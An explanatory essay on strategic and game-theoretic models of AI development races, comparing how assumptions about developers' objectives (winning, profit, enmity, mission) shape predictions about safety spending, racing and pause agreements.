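# What AI developers and states want: objectives in strategic models of AI development

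## What a strategic model needs to know about its players

Strategic models of AI development describe, in simplified and usually mathematical form, how the companies and governments that build advanced AI react to one another. Researchers use them to study how much a developer will spend on safety when a rival is close behind, and whether rivals could agree to slow down. The models draw on game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave game theory its first general mathematical form in 1944.

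In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means holding the growth of AI capabilities to a speed that safety work can match. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that the rival executives Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Whether anyone actually slows down depends partly on what their companies want. If each company wants above all to be first, statements of support are easy to make and change nothing. If they would all prefer a slower pace but don't trust each other, the problem is much easier to solve. Most models assume that developers want either to earn profit or to win a race, meaning a contest in which arriving first, or being ahead, is worth more than arriving later.

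### Two labs, four outcomes

A strategic model specifies the players, the actions open to each, what each knows when it acts, and a score for each player in every outcome. The score is called the payoff, and the rule that assigns it is the player's objective, or payoff function. Payoffs can represent money, but often they show only the order in which a player prefers the outcomes. In that case, payoffs of 3, 2 and 1 are equivalent to payoffs of 300, 12 and -1,000,000.

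Suppose two AI companies, labs A and B, can each race, by training their next system as fast as possible and skimping on safety tests, or pause until the safety work catches up. Neither knows the other's choice when it makes its own. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the following payoffs to set out the reasoning of people who favour racing, with A's payoff first in each cell.

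| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 2 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, so racing is A's dominant strategy, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 from a mutual pause.

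Mutual racing is the Nash equilibrium of this game, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. If one lab switched to pausing while its rival raced, its payoff would fall from 2 to 0. A mutual pause is not an equilibrium, because either lab could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by racing. An equilibrium need not be good for anybody, and a game can have several. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but care most about being together. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, and the theory does not predict which one they will pick.

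### Changing one number

Game theorists have traditional names for the four payoffs. T (temptation) goes to a player who races while the other pauses, R (reward) to each player if both pause, P (punishment) to each if both race, and S (sucker) to a player who pauses while the other races. Any game with the order T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The name comes from a story about two arrested robbers. Each gains by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and go to prison for longer than if both had kept quiet.

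If T falls from 4 to 2.5 and the other payoffs stay the same, R becomes the highest payoff. T could fall because a lab that races alone gains a lead but also raises the chance of catastrophe, an AI disaster that harms every player whoever caused it. A large enough risk could cancel the gain. The game is now a Stag Hunt, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) entry defines by the order R > {T, P} > S. It is named for two hunters who can bring down a stag together or give up on each other and each catch a hare. Each lab wants to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races, so mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria. Both labs prefer mutual pausing.

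Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the contest between the United States and China over superintelligence has this second shape, which they call a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised payoffs fall just short of it. T falls from 4 to 3, level with R, and P falls from 2 to 1. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is strictly correct, but racing still never has a lower payoff than pausing, and it has a higher one if the rival races. A player with any doubt that its rival will pause should therefore still race. The game becomes a Stag Hunt only if T falls below R.

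Even then, the trust the labs need depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. With T at 2.5, a lab should pause only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will. Katzke and Futerman's illustration has payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint alone, so each side needs to be only about 11% sure of the other. They write that their analysis survives if states only mildly prefer mutual restraint, and mutual restraint does remain an equilibrium. But if its payoff is 2.1 instead of 10, each side has to be about 91% sure of the other, which is a lot to ask of the United States and China.

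Another possible order is T > P > R > S, which game theorists call Deadlock. Each player would rather have everyone race than have everyone pause. A lab might have these preferences if it thinks every year of delay causes deaths, and two such labs would have no reason to negotiate a pause.

### Wanting, believing and having no choice

A payoff like 4 or 2.5 has a lot packed into it. Imagine three labs, all racing.

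One developer thinks its next system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe but builds it anyway, because it cares more about being first. A second would give up the lead to avoid a risk that large, but it puts the chance at 0.1%. A third also puts the chance at 10% and would pause to avoid it, but it has nine months of cash left and its investors will fund only a new model.

The first lab is driven by its objective, the second by a belief, and the third by a constraint. In a model, the objective ranks the outcomes, beliefs supply the probabilities, and constraints rule out actions, though it is disputed how often investors really leave a developer no choice. Good evidence of danger would stop the second lab but would not affect the other two. Patient investors would stop the third. Stopping the first would take a rule it cannot break or a smaller prize.

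A change in a state's beliefs can change its decision even when its objective stays the same. Katzke and Futerman describe a United States that cares above all about survival and is on the verge of building superintelligence. It sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds the system and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If it saw only a 5% chance that China would build the system, it would hold back.

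Caring only about profit does not necessarily make a firm reckless. The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care about nothing else, and a disaster would end both firms' profits for good. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is an equilibrium and pacing is not. In a middle range both are, and when the risk is high only pacing is. So to predict what a firm will do, you also need to know how dangerous the technology is and, since firms act on their own estimates, how dangerous they think it is. What firms can see of each other matters too. In a version of the model where they can hide new capabilities for a while, pacing is harder to sustain because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

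Modellers don't always keep the three apart. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lowered the payoff for a country that races alone because they doubt that the first country to build human-level AI could use it to dominate the rest. Their two payoff tables therefore differ because of a changed belief, while the countries' desires stay the same. Roussel and colleagues' model has a similar ambiguity. Two states race or pause, racing carries a fixed 15% risk of catastrophe, and C stands for how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning safely. When C is low, only a race is stable, and when C is high, only a mutual pause is. In between, depending on the other parameters, either both are stable or the leader pauses while the laggard races. Roussel and colleagues argue that C is rising, citing expert statements and opinion polls, and they stress that states act on the C they perceive.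 But a state could assign a higher C because it has come to care more about survival or because it has come to expect worse damage, and the model represents both changes only as a higher C.

Outsiders find it hard to distinguish a player's preferences from its expectations. Economists call two explanations observationally equivalent when they predict the same behaviour. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, pointed out that observed choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, and recommended asking people for their probabilities directly. That is good advice, but an AI executive who gives a probability of catastrophe in public may adjust it because investors, regulators and recruits are listening.

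Risky choices are a poor guide to whether a player likes risk, as one experiment shows. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who chose in each round between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved them one step forward. Unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more at once, but raised their own risk of a setback at the end. Unsafe choices were common, but a separate measure of each player's appetite for risk did not predict them. The best predictor was whether the opponent had just played unsafe, and players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. The researchers turned to these patterns only after the hypotheses they had registered in advance failed, and a setback in the game hurt one player, whereas a catastrophe would hurt everyone. The experiment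 is therefore weak evidence of how actual labs behave.

### What a lab might want

Winning and profit are the usual assumptions, but there are other candidates.

- Winning means reaching some level of AI first, or staying ahead, and valuing that for its own sake.
- Profit is money for the owners, now or eventually.
- A lab with a mission wants AI to turn out a certain way for the world, and treats revenue as a way of paying for that.
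- Prestige is recognition as the best, whether from scientists, the public or other governments.
- Market share is the lab's slice of users or sales, which it may pursue at a loss.
- Talent retention means keeping researchers who could walk across the street to a rival.
- Regulatory position is standing with the people who write the rules, and so some influence over what the rules say.

A full payoff function also has to say how much a player minds a rival's safe success, which race models call enmity.

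Few people have ever believed that AI developers care only about profit, even among those who assume it in their models. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, called the assumption "clearly an abstraction", since people who care about the effects of their products run companies, invest in them and work in them. They used it anyway, as a worst case, because they thought a company's other motives would rarely push against responsible development. That seems right for the wish to avoid doing harm, but it is much less obvious for the wish to be first, or for a mission that requires developing AI before somebody worse does.

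Good intentions don't rule out a Prisoner's Dilemma either. The game is defined by the order of each player's payoffs, whatever the reasons for that order. Two labs, each convinced that the world will be safer if it wins the race, can rank the four outcomes exactly as two greedy labs would. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the corresponding distinction for states, between racing because it serves the nation and racing because the world would be better off if that nation won.

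Talent retention and regulatory position look less like final goals than the other objectives do. Askell and colleagues list talent, along with data and hardware, among the scarce resources that a company can secure by moving first, which makes it a means to something else. A modeller might still include talent in the payoff. Most models stop after a move or two, long before losing a research team would affect profits, so a term for talent can stand in for those later effects. Talent also helps a lab pursue profit, winning or its mission, so the modeller can include it without deciding which of these the lab ultimately wants. However, the modeller may then count talent twice, once directly and again through the profit it brings in. The shortcut also fails when circumstances change, since a lab that values researchers only for the revenue they generate will stop outbidding its rivals once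 salaries exceed that revenue.

### Who is the player?

Saying that a lab "wants" something is shorthand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on game theory allows a player to be a person, a bee, a firm or a country, provided it has alternatives and usually chooses the one that seems best for its purposes. A firm with one dominant founder probably meets this condition, but a firm may not if its founders want to fulfil a mission, its staff want to publish and its investors want a return. Governments have the same problem, since a commerce ministry that wants exports and a defence ministry that wants a military lead can push a country's AI policy in opposite directions.

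One option is to model the factions as players in a game of their own. The philosopher Gregory Kavka did this for a person choosing a snack, whose health-conscious and taste-conscious sides can each insist or compromise. If both insist, the person buys nothing, although both sides would have preferred the compromise, orange sherbet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the Prisoner's Dilemma suggests that the idea fits corporations and governments, whose internal fights are often public. If so, a lab may do things that none of its factions wanted, and anyone who infers a single objective from its behaviour will be wrong, because the lab doesn't have one.

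The choice of players also determines what counts as a constraint. In a model where the only players are two labs, the labs take investors' demand for a new product as given, like the price of chips. If the model includes the investors as players, that demand becomes their objective, supported by beliefs about risk and return that might change.

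## Models in which developers want to win or to profit

Most later models of AI races refer to *Racing to the Precipice*, a short technical report in which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team can finish sooner by skimping on safety. The teams want to win, and the model does not include money.

### Three labs and a prize

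Each of n teams has a random capability c, with all values between 0 and μ equally likely. Each team then picks a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took. The larger μ is, the more capability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 10, capabilities range from 0 to 10, while going from total safety to no precautions raises a team's score by only one point.

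A team gets 1 for its own safe success, 0 for a catastrophe and 1 − e for a rival's safe success, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who builds the AI, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a catastrophe to a rival's success. A company can have an enmity of 1 without hating its rivals. If it cares only about its own revenue and the winner takes the whole market, it earns nothing whether a rival wins or everyone dies.

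In the simplest case, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when AI researchers knew their own resources but had little idea how hard the problem was. The teams are in identical positions, so in a symmetric equilibrium they all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. We can find s by considering what happens if one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

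1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, which is the chance that its best rival would have beaten it by less than ε.
2. Winning is worth s, because the AI works with probability s. Losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the extra chance of winning is worth εse/μ.
3. With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and now its AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe, by ε. That costs ε/n.
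4. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en). If this comes to more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

The second step explains why the developers don't become completely reckless. As everyone's safety falls, it matters less who wins, because the winner will probably cause a disaster anyway.

With three labs and μ = 1, each lab chooses s = 1/3 if e = 1, and the risk of catastrophe is 2/3. Each lab's expected payoff is 1/9, compared with 1/3 if all three took full precautions, since each would still win a third of the time. If e = 0.5, safety rises to 2/3 and the risk falls to 1/3. If e is 1/3 or less, there is no risk. At e = 1/3, the labs still want to win, but not enough to take less than full precautions.

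The risk rises with the number of labs. When e = 0.5, it is 33% with three labs and 60% with five. A lab's gain from cutting a corner, ε/μ, doesn't depend on how many rivals it has. But the downside affects a lab only if it would have won anyway, which is less likely when it has more rivals.

### Knowing where the others stand

Now let every team know every capability before it chooses. The result depends on Δ, the leader's margin over the runner-up.

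If the leader's safety is s and its lead is Δ, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth just under s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which means s is at most Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as possible without being overtaken, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is larger than e. With a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 when e = 1 and 0.4 when e = 0.5.

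There is also an intermediate case, in which each team knows its own capability but nobody else's. Weak teams then take the most risks, and sometimes a weak team wins because all the others are weak too. For three labs with μ = 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these risks of catastrophe:

| Enmity | No lab knows any capability | Each lab knows only its own | Every lab knows all of them |
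|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 1/3 | 0% | 55% | 40% |

In every row of the table, risk is lowest when labs don't know where they stand. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a case in which knowing more leaves everyone worse off. Friendlier objectives also do much less good when labs know where they stand. Cutting enmity from 1 to 1/3 removes all the risk in the first column but a little under half of it in the last. Today's developers can read one another's benchmark scores but can't see one another's unreleased models, so they are probably somewhere in the middle of the table, and it would be a mistake to rely on the zero in the first column.

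### When a lone racer would rather stop

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, somebody always builds the AI, because teams can be careful but can't abandon the project. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), by a philosophy teacher who posts on the forum LessWrong as ikaxas, gives two players the option not to build it.

If neither player builds superintelligence, nothing changes and both get 0. A player that builds it loses control of it with probability p, which is worth D, a negative number. Otherwise the player wins a prize W. Building while the rival pauses is therefore worth (1 − p)W − p|D|, where |D| is the size of the loss. That beats the 0 from a mutual pause only if

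p < W/(W + |D|).

Below this threshold the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. The essay assumes that the loss from a rival's win exactly equals the gain from winning, so the two cancel and a mutual race is worth −p|D|. Pausing while the rival builds is worth (1 − p)W less. So each player prefers to build regardless of what the other does, though both would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. Above the threshold, building alone becomes worse than a mutual pause while the rest of the order stays the same, and the game is a Stag Hunt.

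The players' objectives affect the threshold through the ratio of |D| to W. The threshold is 50% for a firm that can lose only as much as it could win, and 10% for a player who considers catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good. A company that cares only about profit might accept a risk well above 50%. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion today and would be worth $10 trillion if it built superintelligence safely and alone. It could gain $9 trillion and lose $1 trillion, since shareholders can't lose more than the company's current value, so it would race alone at any risk below 90%.

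*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) retells how the physicist Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the Manhattan Project, reacted to the fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. At first he thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to take any chance of ending humanity, which amounts to a prize of zero. Later he accepted a risk of up to about three in a million. If that limit is read as a threshold of this kind, he judged the end of the world to be about 330,000 times as bad as getting the bomb was good. Polborn calls the idea that anyone could calculate the risk that exactly "pure fantasy", and suggests that 1% might have been a more realistic estimate.

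The payoff for losing to a rival doesn't appear in the threshold, and ikaxas concludes that fear of losing can never turn the Stag Hunt back into a Prisoner's Dilemma. This is consistent with the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams cut safety because they mind losing, since there somebody is going to build the AI regardless. Enmity matters in that case, but it gives a player no reason to build when the rival has already stopped.

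Fear of losing still affects how much trust a pause requires. In ikaxas's Stag Hunt, a player should pause only if its confidence that the rival will pause exceeds (1 − p)W/(p|D|). For the player with the nine-to-one ratio and a 20% risk, that threshold is 44%. If being dominated by the rival were five times as bad as winning is good, the threshold would be 71%. The essay says that once both sides are sure of each other, a treaty strictly speaking needs no enforcement, and that the hard part is verification and assurance.

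The essay claims, more ambitiously, that an agreement should be possible by the lab chiefs' own judgement, because some of them put the risk at 10% or more. But the threshold also depends on the ratio, and for that the essay offers only its author's judgement that nine to one is conservative. One reader objected that for an individual leader, winning could mean living more or less forever, which would make W enormous. Ikaxas conceded that the heads of AI companies might well think this way, though people in government probably would not. In their model of rival states, Roussel and colleagues leave the same ratio open.

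The payoff of zero for a mutual pause is also an assumption, namely that a pause is permanent or at least worth nothing to either player. If each player instead expects a pause to lead to safe AI later, and values that at half of W, both thresholds fall by half, to 25% and 5%.

### Two firms that want only profit

A single prize is a suitable way to model a race to superintelligence, but companies also earn money during the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's September 2026 model, each of two firms continuously earns profit at the rate exp(αA − βA'), where A is its own capability and A' is its rival's. α measures how much a firm's own progress helps it, and β how much its rival's progress hurts it, with α larger than β. If α = 2 and β = 1, a firm that raises its capability by 0.1 while its rival's stays the same earns 22% more, and the rival earns about 10% less. If both raise their capability by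 0.1, both earn about 11% more.

At every moment each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a constant speed g that is slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, there is a probability of disaster per unit of time, called the hazard, which can grow with the distance from the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing doesn't remove the danger immediately, because a system above the threshold stays dangerous until the threshold reaches its level.

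Start both firms level with each other and exactly at the threshold, and let r be the rate at which they discount future profit. If they pace together forever, their profits grow at g(α − β) with no risk, so each unit of current profit is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). If they race forever, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but they face disaster. Their value is then 1/(r − (α − β) + λ), where λ is the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would cost them as much as the rising one they actually face. Comparing the two expressions, pacing pays more when

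λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth the pair would get by racing. When the effective hazard is above that level, both firms would prefer that they both pace, but neither can bring this about alone. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up growth at the higher rate (1 − g)α, because its capability falls behind its rival's. So racing remains an equilibrium until the effective hazard passes (1 − g)α.

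| Effective hazard λ | With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 | What firms can sustain |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Only pacing |

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in the middle row, with λ = 0.9 and r = 3. Racing is worth 0.345 per unit of initial profit. If a firm with a small lead slows until its rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing, the firm gets 0.340. Pacing together would be worth 0.40 for two firms that start level. The gain from mutual restraint is about 16% and the loss from trying it alone is under 2%, but that loss is enough to keep a profit-maximiser racing.

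The parameter β, like enmity, measures how much a rival's success hurts. More enmity always means more danger for Armstrong and colleagues' teams, but raising β under a constant hazard lowers the first cutoff and leaves the second unchanged. Firms that mostly take customers from each other can therefore sustain pacing at lower hazards than firms whose progress brings in new business, because the pair gains so little from racing.

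Information also has opposite effects in the two models. Armstrong and colleagues' teams learn one another's capabilities and then choose only once, so they learn only how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond when they see a rival speed up, which deters the rival from trying. In part of the middle region, pacing survives only if new capabilities become public within a certain delay. Disclosure policies that look sensible in one model could therefore do harm in the other. Which model applies depends on whether real labs can change course after seeing what a rival has done. They plainly can, though perhaps not in the last months before a decisive breakthrough.

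Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, so safety research helps firms cooperate as well as making their systems safer. More patient firms also find pacing easier. But if safety has already fallen too far behind, firms lose more than they gain by waiting for it to catch up, so they keep racing even under the strategy that would otherwise have them pace.

Firms in this model give no weight to the deaths of their customers or their own executives. Fudenberg and Koh remark that if firms took any of the losses to society into account, pacing would be easier to sustain and there would be fewer cases in which both firms always race. They don't prove this or estimate the size of the effect. The direction is hard to dispute, since caring about other people makes a disaster worse for a firm and leaves the profit from a lead unchanged.

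Fudenberg and Koh's earlier 2026 model, *Racing to Ruin*, takes up an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Dario Amodei agreed. In the model, two profit-seeking firms advance at full speed until each decides to stop for good, and there is no safety progress to wait for. When risk is low compared with the profit from going further, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If each firm sees immediately when the other has stopped, they go at least as far as a monopolist would, but neither continues beyond a definite point. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

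Fudenberg and Koh then take a setting where two ordinary profit-maximising firms would both like to stop immediately, and let each suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. If trust is low, this doubt leads to disaster in every equilibrium, even when both firms are ordinary. With moderate trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both possible. Better monitoring can hurt at this level of trust, because a firm that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped may prefer to let the rival stop first.

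### Racing for something not worth winning

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of being first to AGI, meaning AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks. Spending on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

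They also find a critical market size below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. In larger markets, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Dziuda explained in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it races, so it may as well race and hope to win.

For example, suppose the prize is worth 10, catastrophe is worth −20, and the risk of catastrophe is 40% whoever builds AGI. A guaranteed win is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so each of two firms would rather that nobody built it. But if the rival is going to build it anyway, staying out is worth −8 and joining with an even chance of winning is worth −5, so the firm joins. With these numbers, ikaxas's threshold is 33%. The risk is above it, so the two firms are in a Stag Hunt, where each races only if it expects the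 other to.

That would explain how an executive can sincerely warn about catastrophe and still build quickly. It also gives firms a selfish reason to want limits. Bueno de Mesquita points out that companies may support industry-wide rules because they would relieve the pressure to match rivals' speed. According to the UChicago Harris article, a firm that can convincingly commit to a safer, slower course should lead its competitors to slow down too. That is more hopeful than the middle case in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where a rival set on racing takes advantage of the gap.

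Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a market with few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because the firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. In a market above the critical size, it makes AGI more dangerous. A government that restricts computing power could therefore raise the risk in a market of two or three firms and lower it in one with many firms.

Models differ on whether more competitors mean more danger. Armstrong and colleagues found that they do in most of their cases. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also finds that they do, with each lab racing harder as the number of labs grows. In Polborn's 2025 model, danger is greatest with two competitors. Every player deploys some version of the technology, and the least restrained version determines the risk for everyone. A player who is more careful than the most reckless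 rival therefore gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer. As a result, all the players end up equally reckless, even if they value winning very differently, and the one who values it most sets the limit on how much restraint they can sustain.

Adding players to Polborn's model makes it less likely that a little extra recklessness changes who wins, but that recklessness still endangers everyone. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's precautions matter, so a lab with little chance of winning has little reason to be careful. The players in both models want to win. The models differ on the effect of adding players because they make different assumptions about who can cause the catastrophe, so better evidence about what labs want wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

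### How much depends on the objective?

Some results require only that a player gains from being ahead. In the three-lab example, if enmity is lowered to 0.1 and every lab knows the others' capabilities, the risk of catastrophe is still 14%, even though each lab is almost indifferent to who wins. When the top two labs are nearly level, the leader can't take full precautions without giving the runner-up a chance to overtake. Any enmity above zero has some effect of this kind. In a stronger result, Polborn finds that if a small technical edge is decisive enough, all players drop their restraints entirely, however little they value winning.

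This pressure can arise even when developers don't calculate their best strategy. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which a population of simulated developers copies whatever strategy has been earning more. Safety precautions reduce a developer's earnings and slow it down. Unsafe developers move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. When the race is short and the final prize outweighs income along the way, the result depends on the risk of a setback and on v, the speed of unsafe development relative to safe. Safe development is better for the developers as a group once the risk exceeds 1 − 1/v, but it spreads through the population only once the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3v). If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, those thresholds are 33% and 78%. At risks between them, unsafe development spreads even though all the developers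 would be better off if everyone developed safely.

Below 33%, unsafe development is better for the group as well, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation in that range would do harm. They measure welfare as the average payoff to developers, so I would not apply that advice to a technology that can kill bystanders.

How far ahead a player looks can change the game too. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, which follows on from this work, a single round was a Deadlock, with two unsafe players earning 2 each and two safe players earning 1 each. Over the whole race, mutual safety earned more only if the maximum risk of a setback at the end was above about 13%. Two developers that want money equally could therefore be playing different games if one thinks a single product cycle ahead and the other thinks about the whole race.

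The size of the danger, and whether an agreement can hold, depend much more on the objective. When three labs know nothing about anyone's capability, the risk is 67% at an enmity of 1 and zero at an enmity of 1/3. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, two firms that can lose only as much as they could win are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so a promise to pause is worthless without enforcement. At the same risk, two players with the nine-to-one ratio are in a Stag Hunt, and inspections that reassure each about the other could be enough for an agreement to hold. A player that gains from a lead will not always race. Above Fudenberg and Koh's upper cutoff, even a firm that cares only about profit does better by slowing down against a rival that never will.

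A player's reasons for its payoffs don't change the game, so knowing that a lab is "for profit" or "wants to win" does little to help predict its behavior. Applying these models to a real lab requires estimating how bad it would be for the lab if a rival succeeded safely, how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the prize, and how much the lab gains from a small lead.

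## Does competition force every developer to act for profit?

Economists have argued since the 1950s that competition forces surviving firms to behave as though they want profit, whatever their founders say about their motives. Under this "market selection argument", a firm that passes up profit has less money to invest than its rivals, falls behind and eventually goes bankrupt, so the firms that remain behave like profit-maximisers. If the same is true of AI labs, a modeller can treat them as profit-maximisers without finding out what they want.

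Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, compared competition to thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where there will still be traffic, even though none of the travellers planned their route. Friedman (1953) used the same idea to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit. He thought asking business people about their motives was about as useful as asking octogenarians for the secret of long life.

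Alchian claimed less than Friedman did. He wrote that firms need positive profits to survive, and that economists had confused this with needing maximum profits. The fastest runner wins a race even if everybody is loafing. Likewise, if every leading AI lab spent more on safety than was good for its profits, none of them would drive the others out. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) credits a third economist, Stephen Enke, with arguing in 1951 that active competition would leave only the firms that had come close to maximum profits.

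Alchian also warned against inferring too much from survival. Suppose two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin every second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops once its two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, through luck alone. A handful of AI labs have lasted ten years too, but we can infer little from that about which motives survive unless we know how many labs started and what happened to the rest.

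### What investors insist on

Applied to AI, the argument is mostly about funders. A lab has to pay for enormous amounts of computing power long before it sells anything, and only large technology companies and big investors can afford that. If they suspected that a lab might shelve a multibillion-dollar model for unselfish reasons, they would move their money and chips to another lab, and the researchers would follow the chips. So even a lab founded for the sake of safety has to act like a profit-maximiser, or a lab that does will replace it.

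The suppliers do have leverage. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. But the argument also requires investors to insist on the highest profit a lab could make, and a small model shows how much the conclusion depends on that assumption.

Let a lab choose a level of safety s between 0 and 1, and let its profit be

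1 − (s − 0.4)².

Profit is highest, at 1, when s = 0.4. Below that level, accidents and lost customers cost the lab more than it gains from speed. Above it, delay costs more than the extra safety brings in. The funding constraint is that investors supply capital only if profit is at least k. A lab that wants as much safety as investors will fund therefore chooses s = 0.4 + √(1 − k), or full safety if that is more than 1. A lab that wants to move as fast as possible chooses s = 0.4 − √(1 − k), or 0 if that is negative.

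| Least profit investors accept (k) | Lab that wants safety | Lab that wants profit | Lab that wants speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.91 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |

The three labs behave alike only in the top row, where investors demand maximum profit. If investors will forgo 1% of that profit, the safety-minded lab can raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.5, and if they will forgo 9%, it can reach 0.7. The first increases in safety reduce profit only slightly because a smooth profit curve is nearly flat around its peak. They would reduce profit much more in a market where finishing a month late means losing everything, and some people expect the last stage of AI development to be like that.

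Patient investors let labs pursue their own goals, which doesn't necessarily make AI safer. A lab that most wants to be first will use that freedom to cut its precautions almost to nothing.

In this model, competition reduces the profit a lab can give up for safety. Suppose rivals push the lab's highest possible profit down from 1 to 0.95, while investors still insist on 0.91. The most safety the lab can choose then falls from 0.7 to 0.6. If the highest possible profit falls to 0.91, the lab has to behave exactly like a profit-seeker, and if it falls any further, the lab closes. A lab with a strong product therefore has more room to act on its principles than a struggling one.

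### Why the survivors may not be profit-maximisers

Dutta and Radner (1999) examined Friedman's claim mathematically in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, an entrepreneur raises money and runs a firm whose earnings fluctuate at random. The entrepreneur decides how much to pay out and how much to keep, and the firm goes bankrupt when its capital runs out. Profit means the expected value of all future payouts, with later ones counting for less.

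A firm that maximises profit keeps a cash reserve up to a certain level and pays out everything above it. More cash would make bankruptcy less likely, but past that level the owners would rather have the money. Because the reserve is capped, a long enough run of losses will use it up. Suppose one year in four is bad, and five bad years in a row would empty the reserve. The chance of five bad years in a row is only about 1 in 1,000, but the firm faces that risk repeatedly, so it is certain to fail eventually. A firm that steadily pays out less than it earns on average builds up an ever larger reserve, so it has some chance of lasting forever. After a very long time, practically all the surviving firms are ones that didn't maximise profit.

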